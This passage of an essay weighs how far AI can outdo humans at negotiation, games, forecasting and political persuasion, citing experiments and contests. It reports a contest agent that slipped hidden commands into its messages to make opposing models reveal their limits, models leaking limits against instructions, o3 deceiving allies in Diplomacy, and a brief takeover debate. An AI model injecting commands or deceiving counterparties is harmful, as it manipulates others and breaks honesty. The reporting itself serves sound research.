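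This makes greed expensive. The acceptance rates below are invented, but they roughly follow that pattern.

| Offer out of £100 | Share who accept | Average amount the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 10% | £10 |
| £20 | 50% | £40 |
| £40 | 95% | £57 |
| £50 | 100% | £50 |

The proposer does best by offering £40 and keeps £57 on average. This is less than the calculated £99 because of the listener's sense of fairness, so the listener sets the limit.

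The lowest offer people will accept can change. In an experiment in India with stakes as high as several months' pay, people almost stopped rejecting low offers. People have also tended to accept more low offers from a computer than from a person, although they may feel differently about a computer that bargains on someone's behalf.

In an ordinary sale, the buyer also can't see how the gains are split. The woman buying the bicycle doesn't know about the shop's £60 offer, so a price of £95 may look to her like a £5 favour. A seller who keeps his limit secret, or gives a good reason for his price, can get closer to £100 without offending her.

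### How much negotiators differ

A negotiation's outcome depends partly on who is negotiating, and not only on the other side's alternatives. In 2008, Elfenbein and colleagues studied how much the individual matters, using nearly 150 MBA students. The students formed groups of four or five, and each negotiated with every other member of the group in a different exercise, such as a merger or a car purchase, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores.

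Some people are therefore reliably better than others, but the figure doesn't show how much better, since 46% of a small variation would still be small. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, a later study of twins by Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, found that when people bargained over a price, the particular pairing explained more of the financial result than the individuals' general ability did. Someone who does well against a blunt opponent may do badly against a charming one. An AI that matched its style to each person might therefore have an advantage in bargaining too.

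Intelligence seems to help with only part of negotiation. In the 2008 research, highly intelligent students created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, according to Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*. Once negotiators have found a good trade, getting the larger share may depend more on nerve than on intelligence. If that is also true of AI, greater intelligence should increase the total value of a deal more than the AI's share of it.

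### AI against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills in MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course. In one exercise, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several terms. On average they reached 87.4% of the largest possible total gain, so perfect negotiators would have gained about 14% more. Pairs of GPT-5 models reached 96–97%, which closed more than two-thirds of the gap. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%, less than the students, but they reached 90% with extra software that helped them track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

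The researchers then put GPT-5 up against the students.

| Exercise | Negotiations | GPT-5's share of the gains | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 68 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Job offer with several terms | 40 | 46.2% | 53.8% |

In the bicycle sale, a buyer with GPT-5's share of the gains would pay about £76 instead of £80. That £4 saving is useful, but a buyer who got all the gains would save £20. GPT-5 was also always the buyer in the property exercise, so part of its lead may have come from that role.

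The students' lead in the job exercise could be due to chance, and they had also just had lessons in trading one term for another. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found trained students about as good as professional negotiators, but we can't infer from this how GPT-5 would do against the very best.

AI may also make deals too readily. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* as finding that groups of people and groups of models made similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

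Small, older models made worse mistakes. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a price settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Several models playing the seller revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions, and two models tended to settle at $225,000, the seller's minimum.

### AI agents bargaining for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, then negotiated without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version that counted. Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people got the stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others got the weaker Haiku 4.5.

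For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12–13% of the price. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, Opus's deals scored 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. A negotiator can evidently take more without provoking the anger that leads people to reject greedy offers in the ultimatum game, at least when the sums are small and the other side can't see what it might have had.

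Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales. Instructions mattered more in a contest led by MIT researchers, perhaps because the entrants planned them more carefully. In the contest, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a tenancy and a job.

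Friendly agents reached more deals but took less of the value in them, while dominant agents took more. A seller can therefore lose the sale by being too tough or give away the profit by being too pleasant, as human negotiators have long known. The agent with the best combined result planned in detail before negotiating. It reached agreement 81% of the time, and ranked above 99% of agents for creating value and 93% for claiming it.

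The agent that claimed the most value cheated by slipping commands into its messages that made opposing models reveal what they might offer. It then pressed them whenever they proposed something worse. This is close to reading the buyer's limit in the earlier example, and it shows how valuable that information can be. But the trick works on software rather than people, and opponents rated the agent among the worst to deal with.

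Knowing what the other side wants doesn't always lead to a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave models information about their opponents' preferences. The models understood those preferences early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered what the opponent valued without asking for something valuable to themselves in return, and the opening offers largely determined the result. These models had room to improve without learning more about the other side, because they used the information they had badly.

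### Finding terms that nobody had mentioned

Researchers can calculate the largest possible total score in a classroom exercise because all the terms are listed and scored in advance, but in real life people can invent new terms. Yang and Nyarko studied this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some of the pairs had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted.

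Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposal kept the price the same in 73 of the 75, but added terms such as a payment date or help with the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs had included any such terms in their own agreements. People who got the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who didn't.

This suggests that ordinary negotiators often stop looking for better terms once they have agreed a price. It doesn't show how much they lose by stopping, because the study measured satisfaction, not the value of the new terms. Some people may simply have enjoyed the extra attention. Still, earlier software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one large trial, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal. That software relied on preferences people had stated before they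 negotiated, and the pairs had to reopen the bargaining themselves.

The AI's advantage here came partly from being a go-between, because each side could tell it things that would have been risky to tell the other. A human mediator whom both sides trusted might have done as well, but few people would hire one to sell a web domain.

### Changing beliefs about alternatives

The £40 limit in the bicycle sale depends on what the buyer believes. She will pay £100 because she thinks she can get a similar bicycle for that price. If the seller convinces her that the other bicycle has been sold and that the next cheapest costs £130, she may pay up to £130. He could then gain as much as £70, and she would be worse off than if she had walked away. The limit then depends on how readily she believes him and whether she can ring the shop to check.

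A negotiator can also change the alternatives honestly. If the seller finds someone else who will pay £90, he can refuse any lower offer. He has to put effort into finding another buyer, but he doesn't need any skill at persuading the original one.

A negotiator who now gets half of a known total can at most double their gains by taking a larger share. Gains from creating false beliefs about alternatives have no such simple limit, so a highly skilled persuader might gain more that way. There is little evidence yet that AI does. Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to look for lies in negotiations between models. Some models lied much more when negotiating only over price, perhaps because claims about costs, urgency and rival offers are hard to check. A typical increase in lying was associated with only about two percentage points more of the gains, and the lying may not have caused that increase.

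These trials involved students, online volunteers and Anthropic's own staff, who usually had little at stake. None had AI negotiate against experienced diplomats, union leaders or merger lawyers over something that mattered greatly to both sides. The board game Diplomacy comes closer to international bargaining, but its players don't risk real territory.

Beliefs about alternatives may matter more when the stakes are high. Someone buying a bicycle can check prices at other shops, but a government deciding whether to accept a peace offer has to guess how the war would go without it. That uncertainty leaves more room for persuasion. But governments also have months to think, advisers who disagree, and intelligence services that check what the other side tells them.

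## What games and forecasting show about the limits of strategy

The limits of strategy are easier to study in board and card games than in peace negotiations, because games have fixed rules and players can return to the same position as often as they like. Computers have shown roughly how far the human champions of several games were from best play, and the gap varies greatly from game to game.

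### Checkers

Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, was probably the best checkers player ever. When he faced the computer program Chinook in 1992, he had lost only three tournament games since 1950. His opponents played dull games hoping for a draw, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. Tinsley beat Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. They drew the first six games of a 1994 rematch before he had to withdraw, as IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) recounts, and he died the next year.

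Chinook's creators later proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly (Schaeffer et al., 2007, *Checkers Is Solved*). They first worked backwards from finished games. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. This gave them the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the opening until they had connected enough lines of play to those positions to prove the draw.

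The best possible result against a perfect checkers opponent, then, is a draw, and Tinsley played very close to that level. So did slightly weaker players. Don Lafferty, another grandmaster, drew 36 of 38 games in a title match against Tinsley and 109 of 124 against Chinook. Players of different ability had similar results because the better player could rarely force a win.

A checkers player can win more often against people who make mistakes than against perfect opponents. A player who knew which positions confuse humans might have beaten Tinsley's cautious opponents more often than he did, without playing more accurately. We can't tell how much more often from the proof that perfect play leads to a draw, because it shows how to avoid losing, not how to set traps.

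### Chess

Chess champions turned out to be much further from best play. Chess players compare their strength using Elo ratings, which predict the average score when a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 as the highest human rating ever and puts the best chess programs above 3,600. That is a gap of more than 700 points. At 750 points, 10^(−750/400) is about 0.013, so the program's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.013, or about 0.99. In 100 games, the best human in history could hope for two or three draws.

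A strong program would therefore beat Carlsen about as reliably as Carlsen would beat someone rated 2,130, well above a strong club player's 1,800. The exact gap between the program and Carlsen is uncertain because programs now get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs.

### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Before strong programs existed, professionals liked to guess how many they would need against a perfect player, whom they called the God of Go. Three was a common answer, though some said two or four.

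Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 without a handicap. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat that version 100–0 (Mind Matters, 2021), so even the program that beat Lee was far from the best possible play. In 2018 the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost to the program Fine Art despite receiving a two-stone handicap. In 2019 Lee played two games with the same handicap against the Korean program HanDol, winning one and losing one.

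These are only a few games, but they suggest that three stones was a good guess. It may be a little low, since the programs don't play perfectly either.

Three stones are worth roughly 35 points on a board with 361 places to play. The professionals were behind the best programs by a few moves' worth of territory, in a game that often lasts more than 200 moves, and this was enough to lose nearly every even game. They might therefore seem close to the ceiling when measured by territory, even though they were far from it when measured by wins. A small advantage in persuasion, such as a few points on an attitude scale, could likewise be decisive if two persuaders were competing for the same undecided listener.

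Professionals also improved once they could study the programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves tended to be better than earlier novelties.

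Some of this improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings. Even so, the long plateau before 2016 can't have been the limit of human ability at Go. The elite debaters who gained little from coaching may not have reached their limit either, since their feedback was much less exact than a Go program's evaluation of every move.

### Poker

Poker has two ceilings, one for playing safely and one for exploiting a particular opponent. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and you can either bet another £100 or give up. If you bet, your opponent can fold, which gives you the pot, or call, which means they match your bet and you compare hands. In 100 such situations, you hold a winning hand 40 times and a worthless one 60 times. You always bet the winning hands, so your only decision is how often to bluff with the worthless ones.

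| Worthless hands you bluff with | Your winnings if the opponent folds 70% of the time | Your winnings if the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | £5,200 | £8,000 |
| 20 of the 60 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| All 60 | £7,600 | £2,000 |

If you bluff with 20 of the hands, you win £6,000 whatever your opponent does, and no other number guarantees as much. This is your equilibrium strategy, and even an opponent who knows it can't exploit it. But you would make £1,600 more by always bluffing against someone who folds too often, and £2,000 more by never bluffing against someone who always calls. To earn the extra money, you have to read the opponent correctly, and you risk losing heavily if they notice and change their play.

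In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Libratus mostly aimed for equilibrium play and made little attempt to exploit the professionals' habits, so they must have been well short of equilibrium. The match doesn't show how much more a program could have won by studying their habits, or whether Libratus would win more money than a good professional against weak players.

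Con artists are closer to the exploiter than to the equilibrium player, because they look for people who give in too easily. How much they could win depends on their targets' weaknesses, and we can learn very little about that from the most that perfect play can win against perfect opponents.

Strong players can have such weaknesses too. Researchers trained a program to look for flaws in top Go programs, and it found a way to encircle groups of stones that those programs consistently misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the method and in 2023 used it to beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. The Go program had been superhuman against everyone who played normally, and its record did not reveal the flaw.

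### What the champions could have inferred

Most experts expected perfect play in checkers to end in a draw, because grandmasters drew with each other so often. They were right, but a draw between two people shows only that neither made a mistake the other could punish. In chess, frequent draws would have misled them about how close the best players were to perfect play. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov drew 40 of the 48 games in their first world championship match, in 1984–85, yet a modern chess program would easily beat either of them.

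Records were no better as a guide. Bobby Fischer reached a rating of 2,785 in 1972 and Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014. This rise of less than 100 points in 42 years doesn't show that players were approaching a limit, because Elo ratings only compare players with one another. If every player improved equally, nobody's rating would change.

Champions could have learned more from the few parts of chess that computers had already solved. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work out perfect play for endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. Experts regarded these as a routine win for the queen. Thompson bet the American champion Walter Browne that he couldn't win one within 50 moves against the computer's defence, although perfect play needed about 31. Browne failed at first, then studied the ending and won on the fiftieth move. A champion who had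 trouble with four pieces was probably making many more mistakes in full games, which begin with 32.

Thompson also had his chess program play against versions of itself that looked further ahead. Each extra half-move (a move by one player) added very roughly 200 rating points, and nothing suggested that the gains would stop at the level of the best humans.

Go professionals may have guessed well partly because they spent hours reviewing their own games and finding better moves they had missed, and because the handicap system gave them a unit for measuring the loss. In any skill, if the best people do better with more time to think, their usual results must be below the limit of what is possible.

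We have less evidence about the limits of persuasion. No part of persuasion has an exact solution, and a persuader can't take back a sentence and try another on the same listener. However, researchers could give expert persuaders an hour to write each reply and see how much more effective they become.

### Diplomacy

In two-player poker, equilibrium play gives a guarantee that disappears when several players can gang up on one. In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, seven players compete for control of the continent. They need allies to get far, but they negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once, so anyone can break a promise.

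Meta's program Cicero, described in *Science* in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system. The planner predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes per turn, and most weren't champions.

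Cicero's success came more from planning than from talk. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) analysed about two dozen further games and found that Cicero usually outplayed people on the board but was worse at persuasion and deception. Its results are therefore good evidence that human tactics can be improved, even in a game full of negotiation, but poor evidence about how far an AI could surpass the best human persuader.

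Newer language models can play Diplomacy without a special planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) presents software that lets any such model play the full game. In public games that Duffy organised, OpenAI's o3 did best and often deceived its allies. But the models played one another, so we don't know whether o3 could deceive an expert human as easily.

### Planning in a world without fixed rules

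Outside games, planners can't list every possible move, and chance events and other people's decisions can spoil the best plan. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), then computer scientists at Harvard, argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that greater intelligence therefore matters less as plans get longer. They accept that AI may become far more intelligent than people, but they expect its advantage to be much larger in work that others can judge quickly, such as engineering, than in running a company or a country for a decade.

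Their main comparison is with weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away it can do little better than the average for the season. In systems like this, small errors in what you know about the present keep growing. If they double at a steady rate, then

forecast range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error).

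Suppose a forecast's errors double every two days and its starting error is one-sixteenth of what you can tolerate. The forecast is useful for eight days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Forecasting 30 days ahead would require a starting error about 2,000 times smaller than the original. Intelligence and better data still help, but each extra day requires reducing the starting error by the same factor again.

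Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7, and doctors 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

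This evidence is weaker than it looks. The scores run from 1 to 9 with an average of 5, and the top score is only two standard deviations above average, so no group could have averaged three standard deviations above it. The paper's table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Family money, ambition and contacts also help people become leaders, which lowers the average intelligence of those who reach the top, even if intelligence makes them better at the job.

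The best reply to Barak and Edelman is that a good strategist doesn't need to see far ahead. A pilot can't predict the gusts over the Atlantic but still reaches New York by correcting the plane's course. An AI could likewise keep its options open, notice changes early and make a new plan every hour. Small advantages would then add up. Suppose two rivals face a series of independent contests, neither needs to predict anything beyond the next one, and one rival has a 55% chance of winning each. The favored rival has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

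Some long-range outcomes are also easier to predict than the events that lead to them. Nobody can forecast the weather in Lima on a particular day six months from now, but forecasters can often tell whether a strong El Niño is coming.

Barak and Edelman answer the point about small advantages by arguing that the relevant contest is between a long-term AI and people who have their own short-term AI tools. If both sides can get the same help with each decision, the 55% may fall back to 50%. They compare two companies. In one, a human boss takes advice from AI, which must explain how each decision will improve something measurable, such as market share. In the other, an AI boss follows a strategy too complicated to explain, and the owners have to trust it.

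The disagreement is partly about how often the best plan is too complicated to explain. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which favours the human boss. But checking takes time, and the boss may have to stop doing it if he or she must decide in seconds or if rivals do well by trusting their AI.

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that intelligence gives much power to manipulate. They mention how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up its bone. But a dog, unlike a person, doesn't understand arguments. People also often get bones away from dogs, usually by offering something better.

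### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is a fair test of part of this argument, because forecasters have to deal with chance and other people's reactions. Until recently, the best humans were clearly ahead of AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true then but that the models are close now. He has since worked with a company that makes AI forecasters.

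In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. In the spring, people had taken the top two places and an AI had come third, according to Astral Codex Ten. But luck matters a lot in a contest with only about fifty questions. On 20 August, less than a month before the AFP report, people were still in second and third place.

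A better comparison pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots (AI forecasting programs). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question for each season. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it).

The last column shows what each score would mean if the professionals had given 60% to the actual outcome.

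| Season | Bots' score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 60% |

Chance could easily have produced the professionals' lead in the summer. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been the better one by several points. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

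ForecastBench, a separate contest, gave a similar result in July. Several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

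### What a tie could mean

The tie could mean that people and AI have both reached the limit set by chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction implies. Or AI may be on course to surpass people, and the contests may have taken place when the two were about equal.

A close result between a person and a program can mean that both are near the limit of the game, or only that they are about equally strong at the time. Chinook and Lafferty kept drawing because checkers is a draw with perfect play. In chess, the best players drew three matches against computers in 2002 and 2003, but by 2006 programs on ordinary desktop machines were beating them decisively. In poker, professionals finished slightly ahead of a program in 2015, by a margin that its makers called a statistical tie, and less than two years later Libratus beat professionals easily.

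Market prices may also explain the tie on ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of the contest, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. If people and AI both stay close to the same price, they will get similar scores even if a better forecast is possible.

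Later seasons should help separate these explanations. If models keep improving at other tasks but stay level with the professionals, a shared limit becomes more likely. If the bots pull clearly ahead, the professionals can't have been at the limit. Metaculus (2026) is running another Cup that ends on 1 January 2027, but a single contest won't settle this. The margin of error is six points per season, and reducing it to two would take about nine seasons of the same size.

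A quicker test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and the professionals' forecast is 60% while the bots' is 80%. Both are off by 10 points, but their average is exactly right. If such averages reliably beat both teams, neither team had reached the limit, because each team's forecasts reflected something the other's left out. If averaging gained nothing, the teams might be at the limit, or their forecasts might just share the same errors.

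Even a clear victory for AI in these contests would not settle how good it is at strategy, because most of the questions are about what will happen, while a strategist needs to know what will happen *if* they do one thing instead of another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters.

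Conditional forecasts can also mislead a strategist. A government that starts peace talks may be more likely to lose the war, but perhaps only because governments start talks when they are already losing. The government needs to know what the talks themselves would change, but nobody can observe the same war both with and without them.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can save a game, change a single decision and replay it many times to see what difference the decision made. They can then check whether an AI predicted that difference. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, but the results could show how much less accurate an AI is at predicting the effects of a choice than at predicting the course of events.

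## Whether reach, trust and time matter more than skill

Even a brilliant plan or argument has no effect until people notice it and act on it. On the third view of the ceiling, influence depends less on skill than on how many people will listen, whom they trust and how long the contact lasts. Sceptics conclude that even a very persuasive AI will change few minds. Others find the same view alarming, because it implies an AI could gain great influence without being much more persuasive than the best humans.

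### Getting people to answer

Felix Simon, a sceptic who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that the hard part of persuasion is getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already have is harder still. Tadepalli similarly notes that people in experiments have agreed to a long conversation, whereas a real canvasser has to start talking before the resident shuts the door.

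Researchers at Yale tested this with Facebook adverts that offered people a small payment to chat with an AI about politics. The adverts went to 8,000 people, and 73 reached a second exchange. *Science* reported the result in an August 2026 feature, which the Chinese technology site Huxiu summarises in *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026; roughly, "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you").

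Some political campaigns had similar trouble when they used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns load these chatbots with approved material and let them hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli, citing CBS, says only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. Vector Political, which sells such chatbots, gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*.

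| Attempt | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yale's Facebook adverts | 73 of 8,000 people had at least two exchanges | 0.9% |
| One campaign's chatbot texts | Share of targeted voters who replied | 1.7% |
| Vector Political's reply rate | Share of people who respond | 5–10% |
| Vector Political's total for the year | 20,000–30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts | 0.8–1.2% |

Vector Political's two rates differ, perhaps because some people received several texts, or because a reply such as "stop" counts as a response but not a conversation.

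Most of those who reply also drop out early. Vector Political says 10–20% of them exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli gives the same range for people who stayed for an hour or more, which would be a much stronger result. If a campaign texts 500,000 voters and gets the 1.7% reply rate, 8,500 people will answer and 850 to 1,700 will have a conversation of some length. If one in 20 of those changes their vote, the campaign gains about 40 to 85 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

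The low reply rates don't show that AI is bad at getting attention, though. According to NPR, a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. So most voters ignored a person's message, in a medium many of them already disliked. Jessica Alter, who helps Democratic campaigns with technology, told NPR that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

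Human campaigners also have to reach people, so AI can still have an advantage. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That gain is useful, but far smaller than the chatbot's near-zero running cost might suggest.

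### How much each limit matters

A simple formula shows why reach seems so important:

lasting shift = share who talk × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose 1% of the people a campaign approaches talk to its AI, their views shift by 13 points, and 15% of that shift remains months later. The last two figures are roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI in their policy experiments. The table shows how the average shift across everyone approached changes if one of the three figures improves enormously.

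| Improvement | Average lasting shift, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| The AI moves people 50 points instead of 13 | 0.08 |
| The whole effect lasts | 0.13 |
| Everyone talks to the AI | 2.0 |

Doubling any of the three doubles the result, so skill does matter. But reach could rise a hundredfold, while the rating scale alone would keep the immediate effect from rising much more than fourfold. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, doubts it could rise that far. According to Huxiu's summary of the *Science* feature, he thinks people have studied persuasion for so long that we are closer to the ceiling than to the floor.

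The three factors also affect one another. A persuader with a better opening line will get more replies, and one with better arguments may have a more lasting effect. Getting attention is partly a skill, and some famous persuaders owe much of their success to it.

### AI adverts in the midterms

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had found at least $80 million spent on at least 164 AI adverts by September, so spending seems to have more than doubled in the last two months of the campaign.

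Republicans then lost badly. The Democrat James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (realistic fake videos), won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races.

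This is weaker evidence than it appears, because AI adverts were a small part of the campaign. Total spending on adverts had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI adverts account for less than 3% of it. If Republicans and their allies spent half of the total, AI adverts were about 5% of their share. If their advertising would normally have gained them two points, AI adverts twice as persuasive as ordinary ones would have added only another 0.1 points (5% of two). That is too small to detect in an election where the polls were wrong by four points.

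Poll errors are also a poor test because an advert that persuaded someone in September would already have affected the polls in October. And the adverts may have put off as many viewers as they persuaded. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Democrats avoided AI adverts themselves and presented the Republicans' adverts as a sign of a party that "doesn't care about the truth".

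The results count against a very large effect. If the AI adverts had been 50 times as persuasive as ordinary ones, they would have gained Republicans about five more points, which would have been hard to miss. But this evidence is mainly about using AI to make videos, not to hold conversations.

A campaign could learn much more by showing AI adverts in some randomly chosen towns and ordinary adverts in others. Companies may prefer to use what they learned in the midterms for targeting. Javaid (2026) says in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data they gathered will help them aim future adverts at very specific audiences. That may not help much, because tailoring added little in the *Levers* experiments.

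### Covert influence operations

Governments that run fake accounts abroad have plenty of money and few scruples, so Tadepalli treats their failures as good evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

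As with con artists, though, we mostly hear about the operators who got caught. This is less of a problem for OpenAI's report than for most. Outside investigators usually have to notice an operation's posts, but OpenAI can see what people ask its models to write, so it can catch operations nobody else has noticed. It can't see operations that use other companies' models or models people download and run themselves. The report, from 2024, also predates the models that beat expert debaters.

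An operation that changed millions of minds would probably leave some trace, such as popular accounts with no real person behind them, but one that changed the minds of 200 officials might not. So we have fairly good evidence that AI has not yet transformed mass propaganda, but we know much less about quiet, targeted persuasion.

Tadepalli's other example has a similar weakness. An advocacy group, the Midas Project, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that posts from unknown accounts changed anyone's mind. He is probably right about most readers, but nobody measured the effect. Fake accounts can also influence people without good arguments by making an opinion look more popular than it is.

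### Voters who had already chosen

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin, Rand and colleagues had AI argue for one of the leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Simon and Tadepalli, the conversations changed voters' preferences more than typical campaign adverts do. Sceptics say that the people in experiments don't hold their opinions very strongly, but this was a harder case because most voters already know what they think of leading candidates.

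In the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the journal's referees discuss an early version that covered only the United States. More than 2,000 people talked to an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversations shifted their views by about two or three points on a 0 to 100 scale, much less than in the policy experiments, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

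One referee noted that people who chose to talk to a chatbot for several minutes might be more open to persuasion than other voters, and that the study hadn't measured what they did afterwards, such as whether they voted. Another noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale. These are fair objections to treating a shift of two or three points as a change in votes.

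Repeated contact might matter more than the size of a single shift. Suppose each conversation moves someone 2.5 points and a third of that remains after four weeks. If the effect fades at a steady rate and the conversations continue indefinitely, the shift just after each one approaches

effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share that remains until the next).

If each conversation adds a shift of 2.5 points and about 33% of it remains after four weeks, the total shift from talking every four weeks approaches 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 3.7 points. With weekly conversations, about 76% remains by the next conversation, so the total approaches 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 10 points. A persuader could therefore have nearly three times the effect by talking to people more often, with no more skill.

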